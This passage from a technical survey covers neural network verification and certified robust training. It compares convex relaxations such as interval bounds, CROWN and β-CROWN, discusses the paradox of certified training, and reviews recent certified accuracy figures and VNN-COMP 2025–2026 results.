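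They verified 200 images per network, with these results and average times per image:

| Network | α-CROWN | All layers relaxed and solved exactly | GCP-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Not broken by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.5% (1.2 s) | 9% (75 s) | 41% (173 s) | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 54% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0% (17 s) | 10% (0.6 h) | 19.5% (248 s) | 81.5% (12 s) | 84.5% |
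| CIFAR-10, CNN-C | 24.5% (5.8 s) | 24.5% (0.3 h) | 35.5% (96 s) | 42.5% (10 s) | 47% |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 2.5% (47 s) | – | 6% (286 s) | 63.5% (73 s) | 72.5% |

The third column shows the barrier, computed as Salman and colleagues did but for a Euclidean ball. α-CROWN reaches it in seconds on CNN-C but falls 7.5 and 10 points short on the two MNIST networks. Changing the relaxation matters far more. A full semidefinite program verified 53% of the images on the fully connected MNIST network, almost all of those that PGD could not break, but it took 0.3 hours per image and was too slow for the other networks.

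Chiu and colleagues retrained all of these networks to have a small Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change. On the large CIFAR-10 network, multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants was enough to verify 47.5% of the images almost instantly. SDP-CROWN raises that by 16 percentage points, but the results do not show how well it would work on ordinarily trained networks or for changes of up to ε per pixel.

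### What each relaxation can express

Many networks compute the same function, and a relaxation can be exact on one and loose on another, so finding the right network might avoid the barrier. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) studied which piecewise linear functions have at least one ReLU network on which a given relaxation computes exact output bounds for every input box.

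For functions of one variable, interval arithmetic can be exact for every function that only rises or only falls, but earlier work had shown that it fails for |x|. The triangle relaxation and the one-line relaxations used by DeepPoly and CROWN can also be exact for every convex function of one variable. The triangle allows exponentially more networks for such a function than the one-line relaxations do, which might make a suitable network easier to find in training. Multi-neuron relaxations can be exact for all piecewise linear functions of one variable, using a single layer.

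Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network can compute even the two-variable function max(x₁, x₂) in a form for which the triangle relaxation gives exact bounds on every box. This is surprising because max never decreases when either input increases, so evaluating it at two corners of the box gives the exact bounds.

The usual network for this function computes x₂ + max(x₁ − x₂, 0). On the unit square its largest value is 1, but the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, point out that grouping unstable neurons does not tighten this bound, since there is only one. An inequality of the type Tjandraatmadja and colleagues use, max(x₁ − x₂, 0) ≤ 1 − x₂, holds on the unit square, and adding x₂ to both sides gives the exact bound of 1. Baader and colleagues'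 theorem does not apply to the Tjandraatmadja relaxation, which uses the neuron's separate inputs as well as their sum.

Mao and colleagues then considered a far stronger relaxation, which takes the exact convex hull of each entire layer. It can still fail. In their example, the inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and the first hidden layer computes

z₁ = max(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5, 0) and z₂ = max(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5, 0).

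The network can reach (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint (1, 1), which any convex set containing both points must include. If the remaining layers compute |z₁ − 1| + |z₂ − 1|, the true minimum is 1, but the relaxation allows (1, 1) and gives a bound no higher than 0. Scaling up the output weights makes the error arbitrarily large.

Constraints that span several layers do not remove the problem. Mao and colleagues proved that, for any fixed fraction less than one, a relaxation whose constraints each span at most that fraction of the layers fails on some network. Their proof inserts extra layers that pass values along unchanged, until the two important parts of the network are too far apart for a single constraint to connect them. The result extends to sigmoid and tanh networks, and the proofs are machine-checked in Lean.

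They also proved that for every ReLU network and every input region bounded by linear inequalities, there is another network that computes the same function on that region and that the whole-layer relaxation bounds exactly. Their construction appends layers that clip the output at its exact minimum and maximum, so building the new network requires already knowing the answer to the verification query. Baader and colleagues' theorem shows that nothing similar holds for the triangle.

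## Whether tighter bounds train better networks

The looseness of a relaxation depends on the network as well as the method, and training can change the network. Wong and Kolter trained on an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so it was natural to expect that a tighter bound would train a better network. A loose bound penalises the network for errors that no attacker could cause, and training then changes the weights to prevent those errors.

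*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) states this expectation as a theorem. If relaxation A certifies every example that relaxation B certifies, on every network, then the best network for A has at least as many certified examples as the best network for B. This is true because A certifies at least as many examples as B does on B's best network, and A's best network does at least as well as that. But the theorem only compares the best possible weights, and gradient descent may not find them.

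### How a bound changes the weights

A bound depends on the weights in two ways. The weights multiply the vectors in the backward pass, and they also determine ℓ and u, which set the slopes and intercepts of the lines. The gradient includes both effects.

To see them in the small example, replace the first neuron's bias of 1 with a variable b, so that ẑ₁ ranges over [b − 2, b + 2]. For b between 0 and 2, the bounds on f = z₁ − z₂ are:

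| | Lower bound on f | Value at b = 1 | Gradient at b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True minimum | b − 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Interval arithmetic | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Fast-Lin | b²/4 − 2 | −1.75 | ½ |
| CROWN | b − 3 | −2 | 1 |

Fast-Lin's gradient of ½ has two parts. Raising b lifts the first neuron's lower line, which raises the bound at a rate of ¾. It also raises ℓ and u, which makes the line steeper and lowers the bound at a rate of ¼. The interval bound has no gradient in b, so for this parameter the tighter methods give a better training signal.

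Other parameters can make the interval bound exact. If b is 1 again and the second neuron computes ẑ₂ = wx₁ − x₂, the interval bound is −(1 + w) for w between 0 and 1, while the true minimum is always −1. Training on the interval bound therefore pushes w towards zero, where the bound is exact. This doesn't make the network more robust, but it makes the network's existing robustness provable with interval arithmetic.

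This works because x₁ reaches f along two paths, one with a positive weight and one with a negative weight. Their effects partly cancel, but interval arithmetic adds their sizes. If all the paths from each input to the output have the same sign, one corner of the region is the worst case for every neuron at once, and interval arithmetic is exact. Such a network can only compute functions that are monotonic in each input. Training on interval bounds thus favours networks that are easy to bound, which somewhat limits the functions they can express.

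### Interval bounds against the dual bound

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, showed how far this adaptation can go. Their training loss is

κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (robust loss from interval bounds).

They start with κ = 1 and lower it to ½, while slowly raising ε from zero. They found in tests that the gradual increase in ε was necessary. They bound the difference between two scores directly, as Fast-Lin does.

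For comparison, they retrained networks with Wong and colleagues' 2018 version of the dual bound. They verified both kinds of network with an exact mixed-integer solver, falling back on a linear program after ten minutes. This kept either method from benefiting from a verifier that matched its training.

| Data and ε | Dual-bound training: test error | Dual-bound training: verified error | Interval training: test error | Interval training: verified error |
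|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.08% | 3.01% | 1.06% | 2.23% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 3.22% | 7.27% | 1.66% | 4.48% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 13.52% | 26.92% | 1.66% | 8.05% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 36.01% | 49.96% | 29.84% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 71.03% | 79.21% | 50.51% | 67.96% |

The looser bound trains clearly better networks at large ε. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the two bounds perform equally well, and the 46.11% that Wong and colleagues published themselves is better than either result.

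Part of the advantage may come from network size, because Gowal and colleagues could not train their largest network, with 230,000 hidden units, on the dual bound. The 67.96% also required an extra loss on attacked images, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) report in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*. Without that loss, the verified error was 72.91%, still well below 79.21%.

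Speed partly explains the larger network. On a small MNIST network, one pass over the training data took 3.5 seconds with interval bounds and two minutes with the dual bound, even with random projections. Gowal and colleagues could also train on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. At ε = 1/255 their verified error was 93.87%, which is poor but better than the 99.9% error of random guessing.

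The trained networks had adapted to the bound. For the MNIST network at ε = 0.3, interval arithmetic alone gave a verified error of 8.21%, compared with 8.05% from the exact solver. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 68.44% and 67.96% at ε = 8/255. The gap was wider at ε = 2/255, where they were 55.88% and 49.98%. Dvijotham and colleagues' control experiment with a "constant" verifier had suggested this result a few months earlier.

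### CROWN-IBP

Interval bounds are very loose at the start of training, before the network has adapted, and training on them alone often diverges. Zhang, CROWN's first author, and colleagues tried to combine the speed of interval arithmetic with CROWN's tighter bounds. Their method, CROWN-IBP, first runs interval arithmetic forwards to get the bounds ℓ and u for every hidden neuron, then runs a single CROWN pass backwards from the output.

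This avoids most of CROWN's computation, which goes into bounding the hidden neurons. Only the quick interval pass and a backward pass remain, and the backward pass takes about as long as running the network once for each class. A later version bounds the final loss directly instead of each class's score, so its computation doesn't grow with the number of classes.

The robust loss uses a mixture of the two lower bounds on each class difference:

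(1 − β) · (interval bound) + β · (CROWN-IBP bound)

An average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so the loss is still an upper bound on the worst case. In most experiments, β falls from 1 to 0 while ε rises, but on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, β stays at 1. A second weight, κ, mixes in the ordinary loss as before.

CROWN-IBP lowered the verified error on MNIST at ε = 0.3 to 7.02%, from the 8.21% that interval arithmetic gave for Gowal and colleagues' network. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its verified error was 66.94%, compared with 70.81% for Zhang and colleagues' own best run with interval bounds alone. At 2/255, its verified error was 46.03%, about the same as the best dual-bound network's, but its test error was lower, at 28.48% compared with 31.72%.

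At large ε, the schedule ends with pure interval bounds, so the tighter bound mainly helps training get started. Keeping the tighter bound to the end helped only at ε = 2/255. Zhang and colleagues suspected that linear relaxations restrict the weights too much at large ε. When they trained a small MNIST network on the dual bound, one layer's weight norm grew until ε reached about 0.2 and then began to shrink, and the verified error started to rise. With CROWN-IBP, the norm kept growing.

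### The paradox of certified training

Jovanović and colleagues trained the same networks with five relaxations and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. None of the tighter relaxations consistently beat interval arithmetic, a result they called the paradox of certified training. The table gives certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier can certify. "Tightness" is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε for an ordinarily trained MNIST network.

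| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous loss | Low sensitivity | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP with β = 1 | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| Fast-Lin | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% | out of memory |

The hBox relaxation uses interval bounds at unstable neurons and exact linear expressions everywhere else. It certifies everything that interval arithmetic certifies, so by the theorem its best network must be at least as good as interval arithmetic's best network. Since training with hBox gave worse networks, gradient descent must have failed to find the best weights.

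Jovanović and colleagues propose two reasons, discontinuity and sensitivity. CROWN's loss is discontinuous because its rule for the lower slope switches between 0 and 1. In the example, CROWN's bound on f is −2 when b is slightly below zero. At b = 0 the first neuron's range becomes [−2, 2], the slope switches to 1, and the bound drops to −3. The gradient just below zero is 0, so it doesn't reflect the drop. In a large network, any neuron can cause such a jump when u equals |ℓ|. For hBox, the jumps occur where a neuron becomes always on. Interval bounds and Fast-Lin's bounds are continuous. Fast-Lin's slope, u/(u − ℓ), approaches 1 as ℓ approaches zero and 0 as u approaches zero, so it matches the exact line at both ends.

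Sensitivity measures how complicated the bound becomes as a function of the weights. If the first layer's weights move a distance δ along a line, interval bounds are piecewise linear in δ. Fast-Lin's slopes are ratios of linear functions of δ, and each further layer multiplies and adds such ratios. For two hidden layers of M neurons, this can produce ratios of polynomials of degree up to 6M², or 60,000 when M is 100. This is the worst case, but high-degree functions can have many poor local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

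The table fits this explanation, but this is weak evidence because it covers only five relaxations and two yes-or-no properties. A more direct test deliberately loosened interval arithmetic. One version widened every neuron's range by a constant amount, which keeps the loss continuous. The others widened it by an amount that jumped as the weights changed but never exceeded that constant, so they were strictly tighter. With a constant of 1, the continuous version certified 80.0% of MNIST images. A version with few jumps certified 81.8%, while the one with the most jumps certified 57.0%. Discontinuity can therefore outweigh the benefit of tighter bounds, although a few jumps do little harm.

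Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the tighter relaxations. Fixing CROWN's lower slope at 1, for example, removes the switch but creates a new jump where a neuron turns off. None of their modified relaxations beat interval arithmetic.

### In defence of tightness

If the shape of the loss is the problem, smoothing it should let tighter relaxations do better. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*. They minimise the average loss over small Gaussian changes to the weights, rather than the loss at the current weights. They prove that, for any loss that doesn't grow too quickly, this average is continuous and infinitely differentiable, and that smoothing makes local optima less sharp. In the example, smoothing would turn the drop at b = 0 into a slope, so gradient descent could respond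 to it before b reaches 0.

Nobody can compute the average exactly, so they estimate it from samples in two ways. PGPE uses only the values of the loss at randomly changed weights, so it works even for relaxations without gradients. RGS uses gradients and is up to 40 times as fast. Their certified accuracies were:

| Relaxation | Ordinary gradient | PGPE | RGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 91.23% | 87.02% | 90.46% |
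| CROWN-IBP | 88.76% | 90.23% | 90.71% |
| DeepPoly (equivalent to CROWN) | 90.04% | 91.53% | 91.88% |

With smoothing, the order reverses, and the tightest relaxation gives the best network. This strongly supports Jovanović and colleagues' diagnosis, because removing the suspected cause also removed the paradox. However, the best smoothed network beats ordinary interval training by only 0.65 percentage points. The amount of noise also matters. On one small network, noise with a standard deviation of 0.00005 removed a bad local minimum, but ten times as much flattened the loss almost completely.

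Another reply is that interval bounds aren't loose on networks trained with them. On an MNIST network trained with interval bounds at ε = 0.3, Zhang and colleagues got a verified error of 10.68% with interval arithmetic, 65.26% with CROWN, and 97.77% with Wong and Kolter's bound. This reverses the usual ranking by tightness, which comes from ordinarily trained networks. CROWN can be looser because a lower line with slope 1 allows an unstable neuron's output to fall below zero, while interval arithmetic never does. At b = ½ in the example, CROWN's bound on f is −2.5 and the interval bound is −2.

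Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite earlier work showing that training on interval bounds makes those bounds tighter and that training methods without them do not. But the error of interval arithmetic grows exponentially with depth, so some researchers recommend making interval-trained networks wider instead of deeper. Balauca and colleagues found that smoothing has a larger advantage in deeper networks, where one would expect tighter relaxations to matter most.

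This reply explains why interval training works better than its looseness on ordinary networks suggests, but not the results for hBox, which is at least as tight as interval arithmetic on every network. The difficulty of optimisation must therefore also matter.

### Training on bounds that are not valid

The most successful recent methods train on an estimate of the worst-case loss that may be too low, and then certify the finished network with a sound verifier. The training loss does not have to be a valid bound, because the guarantee comes from the verifier.

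SABR, published by Müller and colleagues in 2023, first attacks the image to find an approximately worst input. It then computes interval bounds over a small box around that input, with radius λε, placed to stay inside the original region. In the example, an attack finds the worst point of f at (0, −1). With λ = 0.1, the small box is centred on (0, −0.9), and interval arithmetic gives −1.1, compared with a true minimum of −1 and an interval bound of −2 for the whole region. If the attack misses the worst point, the small box may miss it too, and the computed value can be too optimistic.

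MTL-IBP, which De Palma and colleagues published in 2024, mixes two losses instead:

(1 − τ) · (loss on the attacked input) + τ · (loss from interval bounds)

The first term is a lower bound on the worst-case loss and the second is an upper bound, so τ controls where the mixture lies between them. If f is the lead over a single rival class, the two losses in the example are 1.31, which is also the true worst-case loss, and 2.13. With τ = 0.1, the mixture is 1.39.

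The best weight on the interval term can be very small. Melis and colleagues tried weights from 0.05 down to 0.0005 for a similar mixed loss on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Lowering the weight steadily improved accuracy on both ordinary and attacked images. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but then fell sharply as the network became too hard to verify.

With these methods, the original expectation still partly holds. A loss closer to the true worst case does train better networks, but it doesn't have to be an upper bound or use a tighter relaxation.

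### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Papers on certified training often compare their results with published numbers obtained with different training schedules and verifiers. For a fairer comparison, *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) reimplemented the main methods in one library, used the same seven-layer convolutional network and verifier for all of them, and tuned each one systematically.

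Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, an adversarially trained network whose behaviour the new network learns to imitate. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduces CC-Dist, in which the new network imitates the teacher's activations just before the last layer. In AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, the new network learns to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the original. Both methods also use interval bounds and the same seven-layer design.

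Each cell in the table gives ordinary accuracy, then certified accuracy. The first six rows come from CTBench and the last two from the 2026 papers.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.27% / – | 91.27% / – | 47.96% / – |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 88.67% / ≈0% | 78.71% / ≈0% | 46.78% / ≈0% |
| Interval | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
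| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% / 57.11% | 48.25% / 32.59% | 28.44% / 22.14% |
| SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 30.58% / 20.96% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |
| CC-Dist, mean of six runs | 81.59% / 64.43% | 55.18% / 35.05% | 43.86% / 27.61% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 40.06% / 28.19% |

The tighter bound in CROWN-IBP raises certified accuracy by 1.1 and 2.3 points at the two small radii and lowers it by 2.7 points at 8/255. Mixing attacks into training helps far more at the small radii, where MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is about 8 points higher than that of interval training on both data sets.

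Certified accuracy at 8/255 has barely improved. Well-tuned interval training reaches 35.28%, and the best newer ReLU network reaches 35.84%. De Palma's repeated runs at this radius have a 95% confidence interval of about half a point either way, so the difference could be noise. The newer methods do improve ordinary accuracy at this radius by 4 to 7 points.

Melis and colleagues report the highest certified accuracy of any ReLU network in their comparison at all three settings, but the margins are small. They also reran CC-Dist with their own teacher and settings, and on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 it certified only 59.80%, compared with the 64.43% De Palma obtained. They acknowledge that more tuning could narrow that gap.

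Training for certification still lowers ordinary accuracy a lot. Compared with standard training, AD-CERT's accuracy is 12 points lower on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, 38 points lower at 8/255 and 8 points lower on TinyImageNet. CC-Dist's is only 4 points lower on TinyImageNet. On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, CC-Dist certifies 14.12% of images at ε = 1/255, with an ordinary accuracy of 28.62%. Gowal and colleagues had certified 6.13% in 2018.

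SortNet does better at 8/255 without relying on a relaxation of ReLUs. Its architecture limits how fast its output can change, and it certifies 40.39% of CIFAR-10 images with an ordinary accuracy of 54.84%. At 2/255 it certifies only 56.94%, about the same as interval training. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at 8/255.

Better verification of the trained networks could add little to their certified accuracy. At 8/255, the AD-CERT network has 36.69% accuracy under strong attacks, less than one percentage point above its certified accuracy. Its teacher has higher ordinary accuracy (73.55%) and higher accuracy under attack (41.99%), but the verifier could not certify the teacher on any of the first ten images tried, with 1,000 seconds for each.

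## Whether bound propagation replaced the solver

Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the training. A single backward pass leaves many true properties unproved, so researchers usually report results from verifiers that also split the query into cases until they reach an answer or run out of time. In 2017, each case required another call to an LP solver. Most of today's leading tools instead bound the cases with backward passes on a GPU, which suggests that the solver is no longer needed. The control tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* comes close to this view when it describes logic solvers, mixed-integer programs and semidefinite programs as scaling poorly because they make little use of GPUs.

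The case for solvers is that a bound alone may not give a definite answer, and that its guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, which GPUs don't perform. Branch and bound has largely solved the first problem. Rounding errors remain a problem, but most solvers have them too.

### Why the computation suits GPUs

A GPU is fast when it can apply the same operation to many numbers at once. CROWN's backward pass consists almost entirely of matrix products, with a choice between two lines at each neuron. The cases split from one query share the network's weights and differ only in their ranges ℓ and u, slopes and split constraints, so a program can stack thousands of them into one batch and move them back through each layer together. The simplex method, by contrast, moves from corner to corner of the feasible region, and each problem takes its own sequence of steps.

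Software was a separate obstacle. Researchers had extended linear bounds to recurrent networks, transformers and graph networks, but each extension needed its own derivation and code. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) compare this to the time before automatic differentiation, when researchers worked out gradients by hand for every new network. Their library, auto_LiRPA, derives the bounds automatically from an ordinary PyTorch model.

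The library treats the model as a computation graph, in which each node is an elementary operation such as a matrix product or a ReLU. Each type of operation needs only one rule, which turns weights on the operation's result into weights on its inputs plus a constant. As in a network with skip connections, the backward pass processes a node only after processing every node that uses that node's result. The pass ends when only the graph's inputs have weights.

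The graph's inputs can include the network's parameters, so Xu and colleagues could bound the loss over all small changes to the weights, and they trained a network whose loss is provably flat around its final weights. They also handled attacks that replace words with synonyms, using dynamic programming to find the combination of replacements that minimizes a linear bound. With the same library, they did the first certified training with linear relaxations on TinyImageNet.

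### Splitting a neuron

Branch and bound splits a neuron into its on and off cases, which removes that neuron's triangle relaxation. If a case's bound is still negative, the verifier splits that case at another neuron.

In the small example, the property f > −1.25 is true, but the LP minimum of −1.5 can't prove it. Splitting the second neuron, with ẑ₂ = x₁ − x₂, is enough. Take CROWN's slope of 1 at the first neuron:

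- If the second neuron is on, z₂ = x₁ − x₂, so f ≥ (x₁ + x₂ + 1) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂ + 1 ≥ −1.
- If the second neuron is off, z₂ = 0, so f ≥ x₁ + x₂ + 1 ≥ −1.

Two backward passes prove what a single LP could not. Neither pass uses the constraint that defines its case, x₁ ≥ x₂ in one and x₁ < x₂ in the other. Omitting these constraints does no harm here, but it does if we split the first neuron instead. When the first neuron is on, the linear bound is f ≥ ½x₁ + (3/2)x₂, whose minimum is −2, at (−1, −1). At that point ẑ₁ is −1, so the first neuron is off and the point lies outside this case. The bound is worse than the −1.5 that α-CROWN reaches without splitting.

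An LP solver avoids this by adding ẑ₁ ≥ 0 to its constraints. Bound propagation had no way to include such a constraint, so branch-and-bound verifiers had kept their solvers.

### β-CROWN

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found a place for it in the backward pass. In a case where neuron j is on, they subtract βẑⱼ from the bound, for some β ≥ 0. Since ẑⱼ is not negative there, this can only lower the expression, so it remains a valid lower bound. In a case where the neuron is off, they add βẑⱼ. CROWN's recursion needs only one more line, after it has multiplied the neuron's weight by the slope:

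a[j] ← a[j] − β if neuron j is on,  a[j] ← a[j] + β if neuron j is off

For the example with the first neuron on, this gives

f ≥ (½ − β)x₁ + (3/2 − β)x₂ − β.

At β = ½ the x₁ terms cancel, leaving x₂ − ½, with a minimum of −1.5. These are the bounds on f after each possible split, using the best slope α in every case:

| Neuron split | Case | Bound with β = 0 | Bound with the best β |
|---|---|---|---|
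| First | on | −2 | −1.5 |
| First | off | −2 | −1.5 |
| Second | on | −1 | −1 |
| Second | off | 0 | 0 |

β is a Lagrange multiplier for the split constraint, and gradient ascent adjusts it together with the slopes α. With ℓ and u fixed, the best values reproduce the minimum of the LP with the split constraints included.

As in α-CROWN, the search can also tighten ℓ and u as it runs. When the first neuron is off, x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1, which limits ẑ₂ to [−1, 1] instead of [−2, 2]. A multiplier on the constraint is enough to derive this range. Using the tighter range raises the bound for that case from −1.5 to −1, while an LP built on the old range would still give −1.5.

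Some splits contradict each other, so no input satisfies them all. If the relaxation is tight enough to expose the contradiction, increasing β raises the bound without limit, and the verifier can discard the case as soon as the bound becomes positive. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier bound propagation methods missed many of these empty cases and kept splitting them.

The choice of neuron also matters. In the table, splitting the second neuron finishes the proof, while splitting the first leaves both cases open. BaBSR, a widely used rule, quickly estimates how much each split would improve the bound and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. De Palma and colleagues use a quick estimate only to shortlist neurons, then compute bounds for the two cases each split would create. When a network has only a few inputs, as in many control problems, verifiers often split the input region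 instead.

Branch and bound can be complete because splitting every unstable neuron leaves no relaxation. But a fully split case is still an LP, and a few steps of gradient ascent solve it only approximately. To strictly guarantee an answer, the verifier must either run enough steps or call a solver at the end.

On a common set of CIFAR-10 queries, Wang and colleagues report that their method is up to three orders of magnitude faster than branch and bound with an LP solver. De Palma and colleagues, whose branch and bound uses Lagrangian decomposition, report average times up to 50 times shorter than those of earlier complete verifiers. Both figures are best cases and partly reflect the change from CPUs to GPUs. Running on GPUs is still a practical advantage, since the solvers used for comparison can't do so.

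A user can also stop β-CROWN early and take the lowest bound among the remaining cases as a bound for the whole query. Used this way, it verified more images than a semidefinite method and took about a thousandth of the time.

### The competition results

The best evidence on current tools comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition that runs all entries on cloud machines of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 3,373 queries in 24 main benchmarks. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. The 2025 scores below come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), which had 16 main benchmarks.

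| Tool | 2025 score (max. 1,600) | 2026 score (max. 2,400) | Proofs, 2026 | Counterexamples, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | – | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | – | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 489.3 | 683 | 695 |

α,β-CROWN, which combines auto_LiRPA, α-CROWN, β-CROWN and cutting planes, has won every year since 2021. In both years the organisers concluded that the best tools use linear bound propagation on GPUs inside branch and bound. PyRAT fits the pattern with zonotopes, the sets that DeepZ uses. Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, mixes several of these techniques. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with an AI coding agent, Claude Code, and it gave no wrong answers in the main track.

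SuperSimple helps separate the contribution of bound propagation from that of branching. It runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops without branching. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. The comparison is somewhat unfair because SuperSimple ran without a GPU, and the designers of several benchmarks had removed the queries that a CROWN-like method could already prove. On the two ResNet benchmarks filtered this way, SuperSimple proved nothing. On a malware classification benchmark, it proved 120 of the 121 properties that α,β-CROWN proved. Bound propagation without branching was enough for some benchmarks, but not for most of the proofs in the competition.

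Verifying the collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues studied in 2017 is now routine. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT solved all 186 queries about them within a limit of 116 seconds per query, and many of α,β-CROWN's proofs took about two seconds. Reluplex's slowest proof on one of these networks had taken about 50 hours.

The standings may be biased toward α,β-CROWN, because its team proposed seven of the 24 main benchmarks and teams may tune their tools to the benchmarks. But Vibecheck came within 3% of the top score, so the general approach doesn't depend on one team's software.

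### Where solvers remain

The leading tools still use solvers. On smaller networks, α,β-CROWN tightens the neurons' ranges with α-CROWN, then gives the whole query to a mixed-integer solver. This is Tjeng and colleagues' encoding with better values for ℓ and u. Vibecheck also includes mixed-integer solving, and Bright, which came seventh, can pass difficult cases to a mixed-integer solver. NeuralSAT and Vibecheck require the commercial optimiser Gurobi, as does α,β-CROWN on certain benchmarks.

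NeuralSAT keeps more of the older design. Like Planet, it treats the on/off choices as a logic problem and learns clauses from contradictions. The SAT ReLU benchmark should suit this approach, because each of its networks encodes a 3-SAT problem, much as in Katz and colleagues' hardness proof. NeuralSAT solved all 100 queries, but so did α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and Bright. The results therefore show no advantage for clause learning over bound-based branching, at least on formulas with up to 100 variables.

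A tool that uses an LP solver can still match the top tools on small networks. One such tool, nnenum, runs on a CPU and proved as many properties of the collision-avoidance networks as the top three tools. It also solved every query in two other benchmarks, one on aircraft maintenance and one on an aircraft taxiing controller. It fell behind on the larger image classifiers.

Bound propagation has replaced only the solver call inside each case. The search over cases still comes from integer programming and logic solving, as do the cutting planes and learned clauses that shorten it.

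### What the tools cannot settle

α,β-CROWN left 209 of the 3,373 queries without a correct answer, and six benchmarks account for 199 of them:

| Benchmark | Queries | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 200 | 123 |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 200 | 160 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 180 | 152 |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 200 | 177 |
| Networks from recent certified training | 60 | 38 |
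| Binarised traffic sign classifiers | 45 | 36 |

The failures depend on more than network size. VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, was the largest network in the competition, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, which ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. The two vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters each, but they are hard to verify because attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input and passes them through a softmax, and linear bounds on these operations are looser than on a ReLU. The transformer benchmark also excluded the easy queries and most of those with counterexamples.

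Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, far more than any other tool. That result deserves some suspicion because the benchmark has so few counterexamples that a faulty verifier would also score well by always answering "proved", as the designers warn. ACT also received ten penalties for wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks.

No tool proved any property of the traffic sign networks, whose activations can only be +1 or −1. All the correct answers for these networks were counterexamples.

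The certified training benchmark bears directly on the accuracy figures that researchers publish. Its designer, Konstantin Kaulen, trained six networks with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. About 5% of the 60,000 runs timed out. For the four networks from CIFAR-10, the results were:

| ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
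|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

At ε = 2/255, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but it could prove more robust than the other network if the verifier could resolve the inputs on which it timed out. Better verification could therefore still change the ranking of training methods at small radii. At 8/255, it could raise certified accuracy by little more than one percentage point.

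### Memory and several GPUs

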